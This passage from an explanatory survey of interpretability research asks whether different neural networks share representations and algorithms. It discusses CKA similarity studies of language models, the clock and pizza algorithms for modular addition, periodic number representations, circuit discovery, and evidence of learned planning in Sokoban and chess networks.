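where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two networks after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one network gets a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and practically nothing when τ is 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value at those settings. This suggests that shared links typically differ in length by something like 10 to 20%.

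That is weaker evidence of similarity than it may sound, because networks with thousands of units can place most inputs at fairly similar distances from one another, which makes rough agreement easy to reach. A stricter test also lowers the score of any pair that isn't identical, so the trend with model size is more informative than the lower scores. That trend flattened as the test became stricter, so larger models did not show the same clear movement towards common distances.

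### A case in which networks must agree

These measurements don't explain why networks agree. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives an explanation for one simplified kind of network, expanding on a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The networks are linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and their trainable layers sit between fixed transformations that stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width and depth, and may receive the same data in different forms, provided no information is lost. Ziyin and Chuang proved that under an idealised version of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, every trainable layer of both networks arranges the inputs identically, apart from rotation and scale.

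The result is surprising because almost all equally accurate solutions lack this property. For example, if a network has two weights whose product should be 6, weights of 1 and 6 are as accurate as weights of 2 and 3. But noise in the examples keeps pushing the weights around, and the average squared size of the push is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second, and it reaches its minimum of 12 when both weights are about 2.45. Training drifts towards the solution with the smallest pushes. In the larger linear networks that the theorem covers, that solution gives the same arrangement whatever form the inputs take.

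The agreement here comes from the training algorithm, and not from any of the three pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed. Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break it:

- Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, makes the hidden layers depend on the form of the inputs.
- Perfectly smooth training, without the effects of random batches and finite steps, leaves traces of each network's starting weights.
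- Transforming the correct answers, unlike transforming the inputs, changes the arrangement.
- One network may get stuck before it reaches a best solution.
- Each network's data may contain features of its own that affect the answers.
- The shared solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training in finite steps can't settle there.

Developers routinely use weight decay on large language models, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. It still matters for reasoning, because in the networks it covers, the middle layers only rotate the activity, while the first and last layers do most of the computation. The middle layers match one another perfectly because they compute almost nothing.

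### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang tested whether similarity between language models extends to reasoning. They used 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and, as a check on scale, two with about 70 billion. The 16 models came from eight families. Each model attempted 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of the question, before it had written anything, and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. They called a problem hard if at most four of those 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did.

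| Comparison | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Check at about 70 billion parameters | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four base models (none correct against all correct) | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| GSM8K mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Usama and Chang found that, overall, models were less alike on problems they solved than on problems they failed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models become alike by getting reality right. Pairs of models were also more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906).

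The scores are uncalibrated, and the groups are small, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. Random activity in networks 2,048 units wide would score about 0.91 and 0.90, respectively, on groups of that size. Real activity has a lower baseline, but a CKA of 0.897 on its own is poor evidence that two models represent anything alike.

The difference between hard and easy problems is harder to dismiss, because group size would account for a gap of only about 0.01 and the actual gap is 0.067. Neighbour overlap, which has almost no bias from width, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). Among the base models, the hard group was larger, which should have lowered its score. However, the gap varied by topic, at 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions but only 0.007 for everyday situations.

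Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems lead a model to spread its attention thinly across the question, which leaves less room for models to differ. They found a moderate correlation between difficulty and spread-out attention in six models. But a longer question also spreads attention over more words, so testing this explanation requires comparing hard and easy problems of equal length.

In mathematics the pattern reversed, and models were more alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang suggest, after the fact, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. This fits Cao and Yamins's principle that demanding tasks leave few solutions, and it implies that formal logic should show the same reversal. Dividing 200 problems among three difficulty levels leaves small groups, but neighbour overlap also reversed, so the bias in CKA probably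 doesn't fully explain the result. This exception matters more for the convergence claim than the overall average does, because mathematics is the benchmark that most clearly requires several steps of reasoning.

The study's largest gap in similarity is between earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang placed each model's "decision point" at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode questions alike but produce answers differently.

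This is a lot to conclude from one split. Their probes predicted correctness only weakly when transferred between models, so they may have located the decision point poorly. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the decision point comes extremely late. A network's last layers also prepare the next token, so if one model begins its answer with "The" and another with "To", their late activity will differ even if they have solved the problem the same way.

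The evidence from probes and deletions is weaker still. The transferred probes were only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The two deletion results came from different sets of problems. The lower result, 1.5% of answers changed, came from the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so it covers at most 70 answers. The higher result, 5.5%, is an average over models tested on problems that at least ten models had solved, and individual models ranged from 3% to 7%.

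Removing single attention heads (the parts that make up an attention layer) had far larger effects. Usama and Chang tested six models, and removing the most important head they found in each changed between 20% and 63% of answers. But each figure is the highest among many heads, each tested on 30 problems, and removing a head damages much more than information about correctness.

A more basic problem with the deletion test is that predicting whether an answer will be right is not a step in working it out. A pupil can do long division without a sense of how well it is going. Similarly, two models could reason identically and still lose little when this signal is deleted. The low figures show that the models make little use of one shared signal, but not whether they share the steps that produce their answers.

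Usama and Chang found a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Both figures cover all 800 problems, and CKA tends to fall as the number of inputs rises, so comparing 0.612 with the scores for the smaller groups is misleading. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, wouldn't remove this similarity, because untrained networks also respond to the wording of each question, and similar designs respond in similar ways. Comparisons between language models therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one. The problem is less serious when comparing a vision model with a language model, since nothing in an untrained network connects a picture with its caption.

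Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. Their measurements support the first inference, but the second doesn't follow, because training may replace one kind of similarity with another. Two maps of the same coast by different surveyors are less alike than two blank sheets of paper, but both maps show the coast. To find out whether training has this effect on language models, researchers would have to check whether trained networks group the same questions together as untrained ones do.

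### What a score says about reasoning

A calibrated score can show that two models represent the same inputs as similar. But if capable models kept scoring near the baseline on a fair set of inputs, it would be hard to argue that they had learned the same representation.

Neither a high score nor a low one is enough to tell whether two models reason alike. The memorising and searching networks from the underground example both represent the next station just before writing it. If that station dominates their late activity, both will group the questions by next station and score close to 1, although only one of them searched. Two networks that both search might still score poorly if one works forwards from the starting station and the other backwards from the destination, because they would pass through different intermediate stations.

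Landau and Keren (2026) also point out, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that a similarity score doesn't establish what the compared activity represents. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. The state might represent dogs, in which case its response to the horse is a mistake, or it might represent both dogs and dimly lit horses. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle which, because that network may respond to the horse too. Landau and Keren argue that researchers have to find out which later parts of the network use the state and what task it helps them perform.

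For the question about spiders' legs, researchers can replace the representation of "eight" in both models and check whether both answers change to match the replacement. A similarity score can suggest which layers to try first.

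## How to tell whether similar representations carry the same computation

Usama and Chang guessed that successful models look alike in mathematics because arithmetic allows few correct methods. We can test this in small networks, because we know several ways to add and can work out in advance what each would look like inside a network. Much of this research uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

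### Adding on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, and described what others later called the clock algorithm. The network places every number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In addition modulo 12, for example, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

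The network stores coordinates rather than angles. Here 10 is (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1), and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer, *c* = 1, scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, which is opposite it on the circle, scores −1.

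This method has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which a transformer's attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention so that it could only average the two numbers, not multiply their coordinates. These networks also put numbers on circles and learned to add correctly, but they used a different method.

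### The pizza algorithm

All pairs of numbers that add up to the same answer have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre of the circle, and each answer has its own line. For example, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both make 1. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, near the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, near the rim on the opposite side. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

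To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the angle. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is 30° again. A perceptron can do this without multiplying anything, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and absolute values are easy for it. The score for a candidate answer is now roughly

|cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)),

so the right answer scores 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. When two numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction at all, which means that a single pizza can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

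A similarity score for the numbers' representations could easily miss the difference between clock and pizza networks, because both start from the same circles. Zhong and colleagues used two other tests. One checks whether a small change to either number's representation has the same effect on an answer's score, as it must if the network uses only the average of the two representations. The effects had a similarity of 99% in their typical pizza network and 33% in their typical clock network. The other test measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

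Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. So the architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned from the same data. But by a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Clock and pizza therefore describe a minority of the networks they trained, and they left the other solutions for later work.

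### From clocks to card shuffles

Earlier that year, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had extended the clock to mathematical groups. One example is the set of shuffles of five cards, where one shuffle followed by another is always equivalent to a third. A network can learn to predict the third from the first two. In their account, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and scores every candidate answer by how well its reversal would cancel the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this method is the same as the clock.

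Chughtai and colleagues trained perceptron networks and transformers on seven groups, with four runs of each, and the algorithm fitted all the networks. However, a group usually has several sets of matrices that the algorithm can use. They also did 50 runs on the 120 shuffles of five cards, changing only the random seed, and the networks differed in which sets they learned and how many. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

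As evidence for the shared algorithm, they showed that deleting the product of the most important matrices in the network they studied most closely raised the error measure from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that blind guessing among 120 shuffles would give. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. It sorts shuffles into classes, such as all those that put a given card on top, and looks for the one shuffle that fits. A deletion can prove that a network needs a certain pattern of activity, but not that the researcher has correctly described what the network does with it.

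### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) think that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, is also a source for part of the history above. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and dividing 5 by 4 leaves 1. The answer is 1, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases.

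Since 59 is prime, it can't be split this way, so networks use an approximation. Each circle narrows the answer to a band of candidates, and the bands from circles with different spacings overlap only at the right answer. On this view, clock and pizza differ only in how they produce a band, much as two programs can run the same search but store their data differently. The theory also predicted that a network needs only about as many spacings as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain perceptrons.

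Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the first perceptron layer in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A clock should produce a ring of points, but both networks produced a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza network.

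It isn't clear how this fits with the scores of 0.17 and 0.85. Perhaps the later weights of a clock network even out the effect of distance, in which case the two networks share a representation and use it differently. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) had already noted a related gap, which is that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing its outputs for every possible input, without showing how the perceptron carries it out.

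Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues' description may be enough for someone who wants to know whether both networks can add, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it averages.

### A periodic signal with no readable remainder

Language models learn numbers mostly from ordinary text, but their representations of numbers are periodic too, as Fu and colleagues found. The same periods appear in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed list of numbers. A signal with period 10 suggests that the model keeps track of a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. To check, Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens and used a linear probe to read off the remainder. For *T* possible remainders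 their agreement score is

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*),

written as a percentage, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect reading gives 100.

The transformer scored 85 for the last digit, meaning the probe got about 87% of numbers right. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that carries a running memory through the text, scored 78. An LSTM, an older design that also carries a running memory, scored no better than chance, even though its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's.

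A theorem explains how that can happen. Let *v*(*n*) be the representation of the number *n*, for *n* from 0 to *N* − 1, with *N* a multiple of *T*. The strength of the period-*T* signal is

Φ(*T*) = ‖*F*(1/*T*)‖² + ‖*F*(2/*T*)‖² + … + ‖*F*((*T* − 1)/*T*)‖²,

where *F*(ν) = (1/√*N*) Σ *v*(*n*) exp(−2π*i*ν*n*) measures how strongly the representation repeats at frequency ν. Fu and colleagues showed that Φ(*T*)/*N* equals the spread of the average representations of the *T* remainder groups. If Φ(*T*) is zero, all the groups have the same average and the probe fails. But for any strength *C* and any margin ε, however small, there are representations with Φ(*T*) > *C* from which no linear probe can read the remainder with an accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

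(The paper states the zero-signal half for every linear probe, which is too strong. The groups −3, 1, 1, 1 and 3, −1, −1, −1 have the same average, and a cut at zero still puts six of the eight numbers on the right side. The claim does hold for logistic regression on groups of equal size, the kind of probe the study used, because training such a probe gains nothing when the averages coincide.)

The proof constructs an example in which each number has a single coordinate. For *T* = 10 it is

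*v*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit).

With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.01, 37 becomes 7.03, 47 becomes 7.04 and 38 becomes 8.03, so numbers with the same last digit sit together. With *B* = 20, the same numbers become 67, 87 and 68. This puts all the numbers in their usual order, so their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it gets the last digit right for at most 10.9% of numbers below 1,000. The periodic signal is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on *A*.

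Something similar happens in the LSTM, where the representations of numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the groups for different digits overlap. The architecture seems to be the cause. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but when Fu and colleagues let each layer add to a running sum, as a transformer's layers do, the score for the last digit rose to 39 and the score for odd or even rose to 85.

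### Data, optimiser and tokenizer

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from its training. The periodic signal remained after every change, but the remainder was not always readable.

| Change in training | Agreement score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72 |
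| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
| No numbers can interact | 45 |
| Model sees two tokens at a time | 41 |
| Runs of numbers from other documents replace the originals | 29 |
| Random numbers, at the usual frequencies, replace the originals | Chance |

The transformer apparently learns last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, since removing either lowered its score, but not to zero. The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights based on the model's errors, mattered less. Switching from AdamW to a newer optimiser called Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 and Gated DeltaNet's from 70 to 78, but lowered the score of Mamba-2, another recent design, from 80 to 77.

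In models trained only on addition, the outcome depended on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If each token holds three digits, the last token of the answer to 412,487 + 100,725 is 212, because 487 + 725 = 1,212 and the 1 carries over. Adding long numbers therefore requires the model to add modulo 1,000. With both optimisers, probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the model didn't need to add modulo 1,000. The representations then varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes performed near chance.

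The number base also mattered. Addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but addition in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, since 15 is the product of 3 and 5, which share no factor greater than 1, while 16 can't be split this way.

Despite these conditions, released models agree closely. Fu and colleagues probed eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and every one scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 and the other seven scored below 6. The models do converge across architectures and a wide range of sizes, but the convergence is strongest for the remainders that decimal notation makes useful, and all eight learned from text in decimal notation.

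A model may also not use a remainder that can be read from its representations. In one experiment, the transformer trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. That fits the idea that readable remainders help, but the model trained on random numbers would also have missed everything else that text teaches about quantities.

### One task, several circuits

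So far each network has had one algorithm to find. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that researchers can easily find one where there are two. The usual way to find a circuit is to estimate how much each connection contributes to the right answers, average this over many examples, keep the top few per cent of connections, and disable the rest. A circuit's faithfulness is

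(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the lead of the correct answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But 98% of its connections came from the two separate circuits, so its scores don't show that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

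The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant, and counted a failure only if the drop exceeded the noise from resampling the test questions. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

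One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. Circuit overlap is also a poor guide, because its median was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). The evidence on arithmetic is limited to five addition pairs, all in one model, of which three transferred both ways and two transferred one way. About three quarters of all the pairs came from the box questions, so the totals are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

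### When a circuit carries over to a new format

Sharing a circuit seems to matter for arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models from six families the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

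To find the circuits, the researchers compared each problem with its sign-flipped version, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They estimated how much each perceptron unit contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the original over its own answer to the flipped version. Using the model's own answers, right or wrong, gives a circuit that the model uses even in a language where it mostly fails. They kept the top 1% of units for each format, so by chance about 1% of the units in one circuit would also be in another. Roughly a quarter of the units in the English circuit were also in the digit circuit, compared with about a seventh for Spanish and an eighth for Italian.

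Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which could be chance with only 13 models. The results for single problems are more useful. If a problem written in words hardly engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. If it did engage the circuit, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. The model's uncertainty about its answer is much easier to measure. It predicted success about as well as engagement of the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian, although the circuit added some information in all three languages.

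de Varda and colleagues compared circuits within each model, never between models, and they acknowledge that finding the same units at work doesn't identify the algorithm. Their result supports convergence only indirectly: the link between a shared circuit and success held across several model families.

### Checks before calling two algorithms the same

Suppose two companies' models both add correctly and represent numbers in similar ways. A researcher who suspects they use the same algorithm would have several things to check.

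1. Choose an intervention that would separate the suspected algorithm from a rival. Replacing the representation of 3 with that of 4 in the sum 10 + 3 is no use for telling a clock from a pizza, because both would then answer 2. Moving the combined point to the opposite side of the centre, before any angle-doubling, is much better. A pizza would still answer 1, because the point stays on the same line, but a clock would answer 7.

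2. Look for the corresponding step separately in each model. Of the two code models in *What, Where, and How*, one handled Python and Rust concepts mainly around layers 17 to 19, and the other around layers 6 and 7. An intervention at the same depth in both would have missed the match.

3. Group the examples before searching for a circuit, and test every circuit on the other groups. Otherwise each model's "addition circuit" may be a mixture, and two mixtures can look alike or different depending on which problems went into them.

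4. Compare copies of one model that differ only in their random seed. If the copies differ from each other as much as they differ from the rival company's model, as Chughtai and colleagues' results suggest they might, the difference needs no explanation in terms of data or design. Training copies of a large model costs too much for most researchers, so in practice this check has to rely on small ones.

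5. Try problems on which the suspected algorithm should struggle. For a network that relies on a single pizza, those are sums of nearly opposite numbers. If both models fail on just those sums and succeed on others of equal length and difficulty, that is much better evidence of a shared algorithm than a long list of correct answers.

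## How to find a plan inside a game-playing network

Researchers have no short list of known planning methods to look for inside a network, as they do for addition. Games make planning easier to study because a plan in a game is a sequence of moves, so researchers can compare the moves a network seems to have planned with the moves it later makes.

A network can have a plan without having searched for it, for example by recalling a familiar route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as considering many plans, predicting where each leads and picking the best.

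### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play Sokoban. They rewarded good play but gave the network no simulator or search procedure, an approach known as model-free training. For every square of the grid, a DRC keeps a list of numbers that carries over from one move to the next. In the version that later researchers studied, three layers update these lists in turn, and all three run three times before each move, for a total of nine rounds of computation. The network can also build on its computation from earlier moves.

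Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it had to stand still for a while before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters, which solved an extra 4.7% of levels when given six idle steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early mistake is easy to make. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

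The network sometimes gave itself more time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers replaced these circles with the same number of idle steps, the network made the same moves it had made after circling, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This behavior is consistent with planning but doesn't establish it, because any network that gradually improves a first guess would benefit from more time.

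### Three steps from a probe to a changed move

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside another DRC. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their method has three steps.

1. Probe for the parts of a plan. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer. Each probe had only 160 weights and saw only the numbers stored for that square, but it did far better than a probe that saw the board instead. Adding the neighbouring squares helped little, so the network apparently stores each part of its plan on the square concerned.

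2. Watch the plan form. Together, the probes' answers make a map of arrows. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the map became a better prediction of what the agent would do. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it.

3. Change the plan. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activity on the short route, and the direction of the first step to its activity at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

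| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar size often worked too, though some worked far more often than others. The result for boxes in the third layer is therefore the most convincing, because random directions rarely worked there.

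Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training. Copies whose plans the probes decoded more accurately solved more extra levels when given idle steps.

These results are good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is thinner, because it rests largely on examples of plans changing. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of probes on their own network and reached a similar verdict. They considered the evidence for a plan conclusive but found very little for search, since they could find neither two plans present at once nor anything that would choose between them. (The two teams shared an author as well as a probe design, so this is only a partly independent check.)

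The studies' results differ for the agent's own route. Changing it nearly always worked for Bush and colleagues, but in Taufeeque and colleagues' tests it changed the agent's move only 7% of the time, compared with 44% for box routes. This is probably because Bush and colleagues used levels where the agent first had to walk to the boxes. In ordinary play the agent is often pushing a box, and then the box's route determines the agent's move.

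### How the Sokoban network builds a route

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provided the missing evidence for search by partly reverse-engineering the 1.29-million-parameter network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, with one number for each square. The researchers found that 59 of them hold routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

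Erasing what the 59 route channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 random route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Small sets of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, extend the routes. Suppose a box is on the first square of a clear row and its target is on the seventh, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. In the first round, the network marks square 1, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. If the route grows by one square at each end per round, the network marks squares 2 and 5 next, then 3 and 4, which completes the route in three rounds. Starting only from the box would take six. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and the network does it for several boxes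 in parallel. It suits a network that has few rounds of computation before each move.

If a route runs into a wall, the network puts negative numbers there. The same kernels pass these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which allows an alternative to replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first and one soon suppressed the other, but when the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents alternative routes and selects between them. The kernels also encode where each push moves a box, which is part of a model of the game that the network was never given.

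The route channels don't record how long a route is, even though the network was penalised for every step in training. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, but strengthening its kernels by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level, where memorised routes would be of little use.

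Taufeeque and colleagues see the network as a real example of the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. They found the same kernels and the same competition between routes in four other networks trained from different random seeds, so the result wasn't peculiar to one seed. But all five networks had the same design and training, so the result doesn't show what other designs would learn.

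### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a network suggests moves and a separate program searches through their consequences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In a single pass, it gives every legal move a probability. Using these probabilities to choose moves, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

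Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the rook's move is the third.

To find out whether Leela uses information about the third move when it chooses the first, the researchers used activation patching:

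1. Make a corrupted copy of the position by adding, removing or shifting a piece. The change should alter Leela's preferred move but have little effect on the weaker network, because a change that both networks notice may only test rules of thumb.
2. Run Leela on both positions and record its internal activity.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace its activity on one square, in one layer, with the activity from the corrupted position.
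4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move fall. If *p* is the move's probability, its log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

In early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most. In middle layers, the most important square was where the third move would land (h4 in the example), and in late layers it was where the first move would land (g6). Patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

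Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first's. Blocking only the head's link between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking its other 4,095 links together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. For the piece that makes the third move, blocking these heads from carrying information out of that move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond that move. This suggests that Leela also computes what the piece could do once it gets there.

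A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for moves further ahead in the same network. Probes could still find the fifth move's square. Their accuracy for the seventh was low, but better than for a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves. Cruz then tested 609 positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect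 if it compares the two lines.

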